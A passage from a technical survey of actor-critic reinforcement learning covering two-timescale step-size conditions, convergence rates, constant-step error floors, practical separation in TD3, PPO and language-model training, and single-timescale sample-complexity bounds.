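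Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, study the extreme case, in which all data come from a fixed dataset. They construct two one-step problems that cannot be distinguished using only statistics of the data, so any update based only on those statistics does badly on at least one of them, even with an exact critic and unlimited data. This happens because one parameter vector controls the policy in every state, so an update that helps in one state can hurt in another, and it is impossible to determine from the data which state matters more. They avoid this problem by assuming approximate compatibility. Their bound on the performance gap contains a term for the remaining mismatch, which vanishes for softmax policies stored in tables and for log-linear policies with a matching linear critic.

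Some proofs instead assume that the critic can represent $Q$ exactly. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) proves convergence with data from other policies, assuming that one weight vector reproduces $Q$ for every policy when the features depend on the policy. This removes the need for compatible features, but the assumption is much stronger than that of Konda and Tsitsiklis, who allow any critic error orthogonal to the scores.

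Compatibility also extends to deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. Such a policy has no score, but if actions are continuous, the gradient depends on $Q$ only through its slope with respect to the action at $\pi_\theta(s)$. The compatible features are therefore $\nabla\pi_\theta(s)(a-\pi_\theta(s))$. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) adds a quadratic term so that the critic also supplies curvature for a second-order actor step, and shows that such a critic exists for any deterministic policy.

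A convergence proof can also leave open whether the limit solves the intended problem. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves almost-sure convergence of a two-timescale method that penalises the variance of returns. The proof requires the variance estimate to be bounded but not to approach the true variance. If the estimate stays wrong, the parameters still converge, but the resulting policy may not have the best trade-off between return and variance.

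## Setting the two step sizes

The proofs so far require the ratio $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ to go to zero, which many schedules satisfy. In *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation* (2004), Konda and Tsitsiklis asked how small the ratio has to be. The answer generally depends on the two average directions $f$ and $g$, which users typically don't know. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore recommend letting the ratio go to zero, so that it eventually passes any threshold, including the $\tau=2$ of the linear example above. This may happen only after the run has ended, so how fast the ratio shrinks matters as well as its limit.

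### Testing a schedule against the conditions

The 1999 paper by Konda and Tsitsiklis requires step sizes that never increase, meet the two Robbins-Monro conditions and satisfy $\beta_k/\alpha_k\to0$. The 2003 paper also requires that some power of this ratio have a finite sum. The table shows whether each of six schedules meets these conditions.

| $\alpha_k$ | $\beta_k$ | Robbins-Monro | Ratio to zero (1999) | Power of ratio summable (2003) |
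|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k^{-2/3}$ | $1/k$ | yes | yes | yes, with $d=4$ |
| $1/k$ | $1/(k\log k)$ | yes | yes | no |
| $(\log k)/k$ | $1/k$ | yes | yes | no |
| $k^{-1/2}$ | $1/k$ | no, $\sum\alpha_k^2=\infty$ | yes | yes, with $d=3$ |
| $10/k$ | $1/k$ | yes | no | no |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | no | no | no |

Schedules with a logarithmic ratio satisfy the 1999 condition but not the stricter 2003 condition, which matters only when the actor's updates can be arbitrarily large. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) proves convergence rates for $\alpha_k=A\log k/k$ and $\beta_k=B/k$ when the data come from a finite Markov chain and a projection confines $\theta$ to a bounded set. When a convergence claim relies on a logarithmic ratio, it is therefore worth checking how the proof bounds the updates.

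The second and third rows have the same ratio, but only the third is usable. The steps $1/(k\log k)$ add up to about 3.4 after a million updates and 4.1 after a trillion. If the reduced equation is $\theta'=-\theta$, about 3% of the actor's initial error remains after a million steps and about half that after a trillion. With $\beta_k=1/k$, the steps add up to 14.4 after a million updates, and less than a millionth of the initial error remains. To separate the learners by a logarithm, one should therefore speed up the critic rather than slow the actor.

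### How fast each learner's error shrinks

The 2004 paper goes beyond convergence and derives the size of the errors for linear recursions with independent noise:

$$\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k=\beta_k\,\big[V_k+b_1-(A_{11}\theta_k+A_{12}w_k)\big],$$

$$w_{k+1}-w_k=\alpha_k\,\big[W_k+b_2-(A_{21}\theta_k+A_{22}w_k)\big].$$

Putting $w^*(\theta)$ into the first line gives a reduced equation with the matrix $\Delta=A_{11}-A_{12}A_{22}^{-1}A_{21}$. For an actor that descends the true gradient, $\Delta$ is the curvature of $J$ at the optimum. The theorem assumes that both $w'=-A_{22}w$ and $\theta'=-\Delta\theta$ lead to zero. Then, for large $k$,

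$$\mathbb{E}|w_k-w^*(\theta_k)|^2\approx C_w\,\alpha_k,\qquad \mathbb{E}|\theta_k-\theta^*|^2\approx C_\theta\,\beta_k.$$

Each learner's error variance is proportional to its own step size, so the critic, which has the larger step, stays noisier. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that this does not spoil the actor, because $C_\theta$ is the same as if the critic solved its noisy equation $0=b_2-A_{21}\theta_k-A_{22}w+W_k$ exactly at every step.

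To see why $\alpha_k$ drops out, follow a single noise term $W$ in the scalar case. It moves the critic by $\alpha W$, and each later update removes a fraction $\alpha A_{22}$ of that displacement. Summed over time, the displacement is

$$\alpha W\,\big(1+(1-\alpha A_{22})+(1-\alpha A_{22})^2+\dots\big)=\frac{W}{A_{22}}.$$

A larger critic step size makes each displacement of the critic larger but shorter-lived. The actor barely moves while a displacement fades, so it responds only to the displacement's total over time.

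The linear example from before has $A_{11}=-2$, $A_{12}=3$, $A_{21}=-1$ and $A_{22}=1$, so $\Delta=1$. If both noises have variance 1 and the step sizes are $\alpha_k=k^{-2/3}$ and $\beta_k=1/k$, the critic's gap has variance $\alpha_k/2$. The actor's error has variance $(1+3^2)/k=10/k$, where the 1 comes from the actor's own noise and the 9 from the critic's. After a million steps, the standard deviation is about 0.007 for the critic's gap and 0.003 for the actor's error. Collecting more data per critic update would reduce this actor's error far more than collecting more per actor update.

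Konda and Tsitsiklis also compare the lowest variance that one and two timescales can achieve when a fixed gain matrix multiplies the update direction. A single-timescale method may use any gain on the pair $(\theta,w)$, and a two-timescale method may use one on the actor only. The smallest achievable $C_\theta$ is the same for both, but separating the timescales shrinks the matrix one has to tune from $(n+m)^2$ entries to $n^2$, for $n$ actor and $m$ critic parameters. In the example, the smallest $C_\theta$ is 10. The single-timescale method reaches it with the gain $A^{-1}$, which has four entries, and the two-timescale method needs only one number.

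Without a gain matrix, a constant ratio increases the variance, though often not by much. With $\beta_k=1/k$ and $\alpha_k=\tau/k$ in the example, the variance equations give $24.5/k$ at $\tau=4$, $11.4/k$ at $\tau=10$ and $10.05/k$ at $\tau=100$. For $\tau$ between 2 and 3, the pair converges, but more slowly than $1/k$.

### The constant in the actor's schedule

In $\beta_k=c/k$ the constant $c$ matters more than its plain appearance suggests. For a scalar actor the error variance is proportional to

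$$\frac{c^2}{2c\Delta-1}\cdot\frac1k\qquad\text{if }2c\Delta>1.$$

The best choice is $c=1/\Delta$. With $\Delta=1$, doubling $c$ from this value raises the variance by a third, multiplying it by ten raises the variance about fivefold, and setting it below $\tfrac12$ makes the squared error fall more slowly than $1/k$. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) gives finite-time bounds for a single recursion that show the same three regimes: $1/k$ above the critical constant, $(\log k)/k$ at it, and a slower power of $k$ below it. At $c=0.25$ and $\Delta=1$, the squared error falls like $k^{-0.5}$, so after a million steps it is of order $10^{-3}$, instead of the $10^{-6}$ possible with a larger $c$.

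A user who is unsure of $c$ should therefore choose a larger value, but a large $c$ makes the first steps too large. For $\theta'=-\theta$ and $c=10$, the first four updates multiply the error by 126 in magnitude. An offset, as in $\beta_k=10/(k+100)$, avoids this because the steps start at about 0.1 and still behave like $10/k$ for large $k$.

In *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, Haque, Khodadadian and Maguluri (2024) confirm the critical constant in simulations, where the actor's scaled error grows when $c$ is too small. They also prove that the pair converges for any positive constants as long as $\alpha_k=\alpha/(k+1)^\xi$ with $\xi$ between one half and one, so a wrong constant in this two-timescale schedule slows convergence but doesn't prevent it. When they instead kept the ratio of the step sizes constant, a badly chosen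 ratio made their simulated recursion diverge.

### Transients and the critic's exponent

The actor's limiting variances do not depend on $\alpha_k$, so they give no guidance on choosing it, but the choice still matters before the limit. In the 2004 paper, Konda and Tsitsiklis warn that a large $\alpha_k$ can make the critic unstable or cause large oscillations, while a large $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ can prolong the transient, the early phase before the limiting variances apply. With $\beta_k$ given, reducing the ratio requires a larger $\alpha_k$, so it is hard to avoid both problems. Konda and Tsitsiklis call these loose guidelines and found it difficult to say more.

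A large critic step size makes the critic noisy and can make it diverge. Suppose the critic's equation is $w_{k+1}=w_k+\alpha(\theta-w_k+W_k)$, with $\theta$ fixed and noise of variance 1. For $0<\alpha<2$, the critic's variance settles at $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which is 0.05 at $\alpha=0.1$, 1 at $\alpha=1$ and 19 at $\alpha=1.9$. For $\alpha\ge 2$, the variance grows without bound. For a critic with many parameters, $\alpha$ times the largest eigenvalue of its matrix must be below 2, so a single badly scaled feature can limit the step size for all the others.

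With $\alpha_k=k^{-a}$ and $\beta_k=k^{-b}$, Singh and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on the critic's distance from $w^*(\theta_k)$ that decays as $k^{-\min\{a/2,\;b-a\}}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The $a/2$ term comes from noise, which adds an error of about $\sqrt{\alpha_k}$. The $b-a$ term comes from lag, which adds an error of about $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ because the target moves by $\beta_k$ per step and the critic recovers at speed $\alpha_k$. For $\beta_k=1/k$, the two errors at step one million are as follows, ignoring constants.

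| $a$ | Noise, $\sqrt{\alpha_k}$ | Lag, $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 2/3 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

The bound is best at $a=2/3$, but in practice the constants shift the best value. Noisy rewards scale up the noise column, so a larger $a$ works better. A critic that recovers slowly, or an actor that takes long steps, scales up the lag column, so a smaller $a$ works better.

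For linear recursions the lag matters less, because the actor slows down as it approaches its solution. Kaledin, Naumov and colleagues (2020) proved finite-time versions of the 2004 rates in *Finite Time Analysis of Linear Two-timescale Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*. The squared error is of order $\beta_k$ for the actor and $\alpha_k$ for the critic, with a matching lower bound for the actor. Correlated data change only the constants, through the mixing time. Several earlier analyses reached only $k^{-2/3}$ for the actor, partly, according to Kaledin and colleagues, because they used one function to control both errors, which ties the actor's rate to the critic's. Kaledin and colleagues instead track the two errors in separate, coupled inequalities.

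Haque and colleagues sharpened this to an exact leading term, $\beta_k$ times the limiting covariance, plus a remainder. With $\alpha_k=k^{-\xi}$ the remainder falls almost like $k^{-1-\min(\xi-0.5,\,1-\xi)}$, which is fastest at $\xi=0.75$. In their simulations with correlated noise, the actor's scaled error did not settle when $\xi$ was below one half. An exponent of 0.75 is as defensible as $2/3$, but neither is known to be optimal, because both come from minimising upper bounds. The remainder can also be large, because its constant grows like $d^2$ in the number $d$ of parameters. If all other constants were 1, a problem with $d=10$ would need about $10^8$ steps before the bound on the remainder fell below the leading term.

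### When $1/k$ is too fast a decay

All of these rates assume that, under the reduced equation, the actor approaches the solution at a speed proportional to its distance from it. This assumption often fails for policies. In the example with one state and two actions, an actor that follows the exact gradient reduces its cost gap $g=1-p$ at a speed of about $g^2$, because the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic.

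The sum of the actor's step sizes then limits its progress. With $\beta_k=1/k$, the step sizes add up to 14.4 after a million updates, and an actor that starts at $p=0.5$ still takes the expensive action about 9% of the time, even with no noise and a perfect critic. With $\beta_k=k^{-6/7}$, they add up to 44, and the actor takes that action less than 3% of the time.

Singh and colleagues cover this case for bounded parameter sets. If a measure of the remaining error falls at a rate proportional to its square, $\beta_k=1/k$ guarantees only an error of order $1/\log k$. The exponents $a=4/7$ and $b=6/7$ guarantee $k^{-1/7}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, the second bound is smaller only after several trillion steps. The sum of the actor's step sizes is a better guide for a real run, and it can be computed in advance.

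Their own actor-critic result uses the logarithmic ratio from the first table and converges much faster, with a value gap of order $(\log k)/k$ and a critic error of order $k^{-1/2}\log k$. The speed comes from the constraint on the policy. The best allowed policies lie on the boundary of the parameter set, where the gradient pushes outwards and the projection holds the actor in place, so the critic's target stops moving. The gap is measured against the best policy inside the constraint, so it excludes the loss from the constraint itself, such as the 4.7% of expensive actions under the clipping discussed earlier.

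### Averaging the iterates

The constant $c$ is hard to choose because it depends on the unknown $\Delta$. Polyak-Ruppert averaging removes this problem by having the learner take steps that shrink more slowly than $1/k$ and report the running average of its parameters. Konda and Tsitsiklis observe that this is itself a two-timescale method, in which the average is the slow variable with $\beta_k=1/k$ and $\Delta=1$. Their theory explains why averaging reaches the best possible variance without knowledge of the matrix.

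A two-timescale method can average each learner's iterates over time. *Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that both averages have an expected error of order $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ steps. Without averaging, a critic with $\alpha_k=k^{-2/3}$ has an error of order $n^{-1/3}$. At a million steps, the error is about 0.001 with averaging and 0.01 without, up to constants. The averages also match the variance that the best gain matrices would give each learner. Without averaging, no choice of gains could achieve this for both learners at once, because one of them has to be the fast one.

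The result is a finite-time central limit theorem. It bounds the distance between the distribution of the scaled error and a normal distribution, which is needed to put error bars on a run of finite length. The bound is smallest, at order $n^{-1/4}$, for the exponents $a=\tfrac12+1/\log n$ and $b=a+1/\log n$. With equal constants in the two step sizes, these exponents make the ratio $\alpha_n/\beta_n$ at the end of the run equal to $n^{1/\log n}=e\approx2.7$, whatever the run's length. The analysis assumes that the ratio exceeds a problem-dependent threshold from the first step. With these step sizes, it would not cover a problem with a threshold of 20, so the exponents are safe only with a large constant in $\alpha_k$.

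Kong and colleagues assume noise with mean zero given the past, which excludes data from one continuous run. *Gaussian Approximation for Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2025) covers the last iterate, without averaging, and allows Markov noise. All of these results are for pairs of linear equations with one solution. In a nonlinear problem, if the policy is still moving between regions, averaging its parameters can give a policy worse than any of those averaged.

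### Constant step sizes and the error floor

Most practical runs keep the step sizes constant for long stretches. With a single learner, the error caused by the starting point then shrinks geometrically, but an error proportional to the step size remains however long the run. Halving the step size halves this remaining error and doubles the time needed to reach it.

With two learners the floor has more parts. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, prove that the pair settles into a fixed distribution and split its error into bias and variance. (They write $\alpha$ for the slow step and $\beta$ for the fast one. The formulas here keep $\alpha$ for the critic.) The actor's variance is proportional to its own step $\beta$, and the critic's to $\alpha$. The actor's bias, however, contains a term proportional to $\alpha$, because the actor takes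 in the critic's systematic error at every step. The actor's mean squared error is therefore of order

$$\beta+\alpha^2.$$

If the critic's step size is $\alpha=0.1$ and the actor's is $\beta=0.001$, the terms $\beta$ and $\alpha^2$ are 0.001 and 0.01. The critic's term dominates, so cutting $\beta$ by a factor of ten makes the run slower and hardly more accurate. Cutting $\alpha$ to 0.01 instead reduces the critic's term to 0.0001, which makes the actor's term the larger one. If an actor stalls at a level that doesn't change with its own learning rate, the critic's learning rate may be too high.

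*Finite-Time Performance Bounds and Adaptive Learning Rate Selection* (Gupta, Srikant and Ying, 2019) bounds the floor for both errors together by a multiple of $\alpha^2/\beta$. This wrongly suggests that the floor rises as $\beta$ shrinks. The bound grows only because of the proof technique.

The bias in linear recursions comes from correlated data, and averaging over time does not remove it. Richardson-Romberg extrapolation removes its main part, which is proportional to the step sizes. This method runs the algorithm with $(\alpha,\beta)$ and again with $(2\alpha,2\beta)$, averages each run, and takes twice the first average minus the second. Kwon and colleagues show that this reduces the mean squared error to order $\alpha^4+1/t$ after $t$ steps.

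Nonlinear recursions have an additional bias term. In *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026) find a bias with parts proportional to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\beta^2/\alpha$. They warn that extrapolation needs different weights when the two steps shrink along a power law. With $\beta=\alpha^{1.5}$, for example, halving $\alpha$ divides the three parts by 2, 2.8 and 4, and the usual weights cancel only the first. If the ratio of the steps stays fixed between runs, halving both steps halves all three parts, so the usual weights work.

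Gupta and colleagues' more lasting contribution is a rule for when to lower the step sizes, which doesn't require knowing the solution. Their algorithm keeps both steps constant and records how far the parameters have moved from where they started. This distance grows during the transient and levels off once the error reaches its floor. When the slope of a line fitted through the last $N$ distances falls below a threshold, the algorithm reduces both steps and starts measuring from the current point. In experiments with a gradient-TD method on two control tasks, Mountain Car and Inverted Pendulum, the rule converged significantly faster than a tuned polynomial decay. Those experiments evaluated fixed random policies, so they support the rule only for a critic on its own.

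### Separation in neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning rarely uses a decaying schedule with a growing ratio. Practitioners separate the learners in four other ways:

- a higher learning rate for the critic;
- several critic updates for each actor update;
- a delay, so that the actor moves only at every $d$-th step;
- a warm-up, in which the critic trains alone before the actor starts.

With plain gradient steps on fresh data, $\tau$ is roughly the ratio of the critic's learning rate to the actor's, multiplied by the number of critic updates per actor update. A critic with twice the learning rate and five updates per actor update gives $\tau\approx10$. In practice this estimate can be misleading. The Adam optimiser rescales each gradient so that a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the size of the loss, so the ratio of learning rates is a poor guide to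 how fast the actor's and critic's outputs change. Repeated updates on one batch also pull the critic towards the best fit for that batch, including its sampling error, whereas the theory assumes new data at each step.

The best-known delayed method is TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. In one experiment on a simulated hopping robot, they varied how quickly the critic's targets changed. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged at every speed. With a policy that learned from the critic at the same time, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. The divergence therefore came from the coupling between the learners, as in the linear example, so TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates. It also takes the smaller of two critics' estimates and adds noise to the actions used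 in the targets. Adding just one of these three changes to the baseline helped little in most tasks, so TD3's success can't be credited to the delay alone.

TD3 updates its critic twice per actor update, with the same learning rate for both networks, so its nominal ratio is 2. The critic can learn much more slowly than this ratio suggests, because it learns from a target network, a copy of the critic that moves 0.5% of the way towards it at each actor update. With a single state, a constant reward and a discount factor of 0.99, each update of the copy closes only 0.005 × 0.01 of the gap to the true value, even if the critic fits its target perfectly. The gap therefore takes 20,000 actor updates to shrink to about a third. The actor may tolerate this error, because an error in the overall level does not change which action looks best. But the critic can be almost as slow to learn differences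 between actions that show up only many steps later.

PPO has even less nominal separation. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) uses one learning rate and the same number of passes over the data for both networks in its simulated-robot settings, so $\tau\approx1$. This is workable because of two features described above, the limit on each policy update and the factor $1-\lambda$ (only 0.05 at the usual $\lambda=0.95$) on the critic's errors at later states.

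*Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) extends the two-timescale theory to neural critics. (RUDDER is a method that redistributes delayed rewards.) The proof allows deep networks for both the actor and the critic, and a policy that becomes greedier during training. Its assumptions include decaying step sizes with a vanishing ratio and a critic that settles at a locally attracting point for each policy. The convergence result is local, and practitioners use a different step-size schedule.

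The critic's starting point matters more when training language models, because the policy is capable from the first step while the critic often starts as a poor value function. The two-action example showed that a critic of the wrong sign can mislead the actor. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, trained a reasoning model with a critic learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and an actor learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$, and fitted the critic to the initial policy before updating the policy. The full method scored about 60 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Without the critic's pretraining, training collapsed and the score peaked at about 11. This is strong evidence, though from one system, that pretraining the critic helps, and that a learning-rate ratio of 2 was not enough on its own to prevent the collapse.

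Some methods avoid having to set two step sizes. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024), samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it has no learned critic and no second timescale. The drawbacks are the extra sampling and the lack of credit for individual steps within an answer.

Measuring how quickly the critic recovers is more reliable than using any of these nominal ratios. One can freeze the actor, keep collecting data from its policy, and count the updates the critic needs to recover. The actor's step size should then be small enough that the policy changes little over that many updates. The measurement needs repeating because recovery slows as the policy becomes more deterministic. In the two-action example with $\alpha=0.01$, the critic needs about 400 updates at $p=0.5$ and about 10,000 at $p=0.99$.

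### Symptoms and tests

Most failures of timescale separation look like other problems at first, and several have the same symptom. The freezing test distinguishes many of them, because error from the critic's lag disappears when the actor stops updating, while error from the features or targets remains.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Critic error jumps after each actor change | The actor moves faster than the critic recovers | Freeze the actor and train the critic on new data. If the error falls back, reduce $\beta$ or add critic updates. If it stays high, the critic's features or network cannot fit the values. |
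| Predicted value stays above realised return | The actor seeks out actions the critic overrates, or the critic still describes an earlier, better policy | Run the current policy from stored states and compare returns with predictions. Freeze the actor and compare again. A gap that closes was lag. One that persists points to biased targets, and the smaller of two critics may help. |
| Returns rise and fall in cycles | The timescale ratio is near or below its threshold | Halve $\beta$ and leave $\alpha$ alone. Swings caused by lag die out faster. Swings that keep their size and take twice as many updates come from the reduced equation itself. |
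| No progress, parameters still drifting steadily | The actor's steps are too small or have decayed too early | Add up the actor's step sizes so far. Raise $\beta$ or slow its decay, and see whether the drift speeds up. |
| No progress, parameters fluctuating around one place | The run has reached the floor for its constant steps | Lower $\alpha$ alone, then $\beta$ alone. The change that improves the return identifies the term that sets the floor. |
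| No progress, policy almost deterministic | The critic gets too little data on the other actions | Force the rare actions in some states and compare their returns with the critic's estimates. |

The last test is necessary because the critic's average error can go to zero while its estimates stay wrong, as in the two-action example. Cycling that shrinks over time is compatible with convergence, as the linear example showed, so only cycling that persists or grows calls for a smaller actor step.

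## Equal or reversed step sizes

Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorems need a critic that becomes ever faster relative to the actor, yet PPO trains with a ratio of about 1. Newer proofs show that a constant ratio can be enough, and one family of methods makes the actor the faster learner. Researchers mostly compare these methods by sample complexity, the number of steps of experience a method needs to reach an accuracy $\epsilon$. If it is of order $\epsilon^{-2}$, halving $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples the number of samples. (The counts below ignore logarithmic factors.)

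### What ε measures

Papers use the same letter for at least three quantities:

- the squared gradient norm, $\mathbb{E}|\nabla J(\theta)|^2\le\epsilon$, which shows that the policy is near a stationary point but not that it is good;
- the optimality gap, $J^*-J(\theta)\le\epsilon$, where $J^*$ is the best achievable return;
- the critic's mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}|w-w^*(\theta)|^2\le\epsilon$, which by itself does not measure the policy.

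The first two are related when the policy is a softmax with one parameter for each state-action pair. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* uses an inequality called gradient domination, which holds for such policies if training can start in every state:

$$J^*-J(\theta)\le C\,|\nabla J(\theta)|.$$

Reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ therefore requires a squared gradient norm of order $\epsilon^2$. A method that needs $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples to bring the squared gradient norm down to $\epsilon$ needs $\epsilon^{-4}$ to do the same for the gap. Likewise, a sample count of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ becomes $\epsilon^{-5}$. This conversion doesn't hold for general policies, because the gradient is also zero at a bad local optimum.

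The constant $C$ can be large. In the example with one state and two actions, the slope of $J$ has size $p(1-p)$ and the gap is $1-p$, so the gap equals the slope divided by $p$. The slope is 0.0099 at both $p=0.99$ and $p=0.01$, but the gap is 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. In general, $C$ is larger when the policy's probability of choosing a best action falls lower during training.

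Bounds also differ in which policy they cover. A last-iterate bound applies to the policy the user ends up with. Many bounds cover only the average over the run or the best policy in it, and the user may not know which policy was best.

### The two-timescale baseline

The first finite-sample bounds for two-timescale actor-critic methods appeared in 2020. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, studied the basic algorithm with one update of each learner per step, average reward, a linear TD(0) critic that learns state values, and data from one continuous run. They assume uniform mixing and a uniformly negative definite $A_\theta$, and they project the critic onto a ball. With critic steps $\alpha_k=k^{-a}$ and actor steps $\beta_k=k^{-b}$, they prove that after $T$ steps

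$$\min_{k\le T}\mathbb{E}|\nabla J(\theta_k)|^2\;\lesssim\;\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}+T^{-(1-b)}+T^{-a}+T^{-2(b-a)}.$$

The first term is an error floor from the critic's features, since Wu and colleagues do not require compatible ones. The second term is large if the actor's steps shrink too fast for it to make much progress. The third comes from noise, mainly in the critic. The last is the square of the critic's lag, and the lag is about $\beta_k/\alpha_k$. At $a=2/5$ and $b=3/5$, all three powers of $T$ equal $T^{-2/5}$, so the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples. These critic steps violate the condition $\sum\alpha_k^2<\infty$, so the almost-sure theorems do not cover the schedule with the best bound in expectation.

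Wu and colleagues compare this with earlier analyses in which the critic restarts after each actor update. Those analyses needed about $\epsilon^{-2}$ actor updates, with $t$ critic samples at update $t$, for a total of about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. Continuing from the previous critic avoids needing that many.

Xu, Wang and Liang (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, independently reached $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ with the same exponents for a discounted problem. Their critic uses compatible features and learns from simulated returns. Each step starts a new run from the current state and action, which lasts a random time, about 200 steps on average at $\gamma=0.99$. The method therefore needs a simulator that can restart from any state and action. The sample count also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, which is $10^{10}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

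For the natural-gradient version, Xu and colleagues bound the optimality gap instead. With $\alpha_k=k^{-1/2}$ and $\beta_k=k^{-3/4}$, the method needs $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples to bring the gap within $\epsilon$, up to an error from the limits of the policy class. For tabular softmax policies, this bound is better than the ordinary method's, whose $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ converts to $\epsilon^{-5}$ for the gap.

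### Bounding both errors together

At equal exponents, $a=b$, the lag term $T^{-2(b-a)}$ equals 1, so the bound of Wu and colleagues no longer shows convergence. The algorithm may still converge, because the bound treats every actor step as full-size. An actor that follows a gradient slows down as the gradient shrinks, which also slows the critic's target.

Castro and Meir's early proof has the same limitation. Di Castro and Meir (2010), in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm*, analysed a method with average reward, a linear TD($\lambda$) critic and an actor that uses the TD error. All step sizes are fixed multiples of one sequence, so $\tau$ is constant. With probability one, the iterates follow a joint differential equation for both learners, and along its solutions

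$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}|\nabla J(\theta(t))|\;\le\;\frac{B_1}{\tau}+\frac{B_2}{\tau_J}+B_3\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}},$$

where $\tau_J$ is the corresponding ratio for the average-reward estimate. The policy therefore keeps returning to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and a faster critic makes the neighbourhood smaller but adds noise. The terms with $\tau$ and $\tau_J$ do not describe where the equation comes to rest. At any resting point, $w$ equals $w^*(\theta)$ whatever the ratio is, so only the feature error remains. The extra terms allow for solutions that never settle, such as the cycle at $\tau=2$ in the linear example.

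Di Castro and Meir tested their single-timescale method on three random decision problems against the first algorithm from the 2009 paper on natural actor-critics. Their method improved faster at the start on all three, and later reached a higher average reward on two and a lower one on the third. They suggest starting with one timescale and gradually switching to two.

Small-gain arguments rely on the actor slowing down to remove the neighbourhood. They come from control theory, where engineers use them to check whether a loop of two connected systems is stable. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop.

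The linear example shows the calculation. With the critic's gap $e=w-\theta$, its equations become

$$\theta'=-\theta-3e,\qquad e'=-(\tau-3)\,e+\theta.$$

If $|e|$ stays below 1, the first equation eventually keeps $|\theta|$ at or below 3, so the gain from critic to actor is 3. Similarly, the gain from actor to critic is $1/(\tau-3)$. The product of the two gains is below 1 when $\tau>6$. At $\tau=10$ it is 0.43, so each pass around the loop more than halves the error. The true threshold is $\tau=2$, so this condition is stricter than necessary, but it shows that a constant ratio is enough for convergence.

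For an actor-critic method, let $G$ be the average of $\mathbb{E}|\nabla J(\theta_k)|^2$ over a run and $Z$ the average of the critic's squared error. In simplified form, the two inequalities are

$$G\le P+c_1Z,\qquad Z\le R+\frac{c_2}{\tau^2}\,G.$$

The first is the descent argument, in which critic errors can spoil the actor's progress. The second holds because the target moves only as far as the actor does, and the actor's average step is proportional to the gradient plus the critic's error. (The actor's noise moves the target too, but its effects mostly cancel if $w^*(\theta)$ is smooth.) $P$ and $R$ contain the starting error and the noise. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

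$$G\le\frac{P+c_1R}{1-c_1c_2/\tau^2}\qquad\text{if }\tau^2>c_1c_2.$$

The lag no longer adds a separate term and only increases the constant. With both step sizes proportional to $k^{-1/2}$, $P$ and $R$ decrease as $T^{-1/2}$, so bringing the squared gradient norm below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples.

Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, proved a bound of this order, $O(\mu^{-2}\epsilon^{-2})$, where $\mu$ measures how well conditioned the critic's problem is. They used a nonlinear version of the small-gain theorem, in which a gain may depend on the size of the disturbance. Their result covers discounted problems with a linear TD(0) critic and assumes independent samples. Chen and Zhao later obtained the same order with data from one continuous run.

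### Reaching an optimal policy at one timescale

An $\epsilon^{-2}$ bound on the squared gradient norm converts to only $\epsilon^{-4}$ for the gap. No algorithm can do better than $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the gap, so the two orders are far apart. An earlier paper by Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues improved $\epsilon^{-4}$ to $\epsilon^{-3}$ for tabular softmax policies, using gradient domination inside the proof instead of converting at the end. Let $x_k$ be the optimality gap plus the critic's squared error, and let $\eta_k$ be the common order of the step sizes. Then, ignoring constants,

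$$x_{k+1}\le x_k-\eta_kx_k^2+\eta_k^2.$$

Noise stops progress when $x_k$ is about $\sqrt{\eta_k}$, and even without noise $x_k$ cannot fall faster than one over the sum of the step sizes. With $\eta_k=k^{-b}$, these two limits are $k^{-b/2}$ and $k^{-(1-b)}$. They are equal at $b=2/3$, where both are $k^{-1/3}$, so $x_k$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ steps to reach $\epsilon$.

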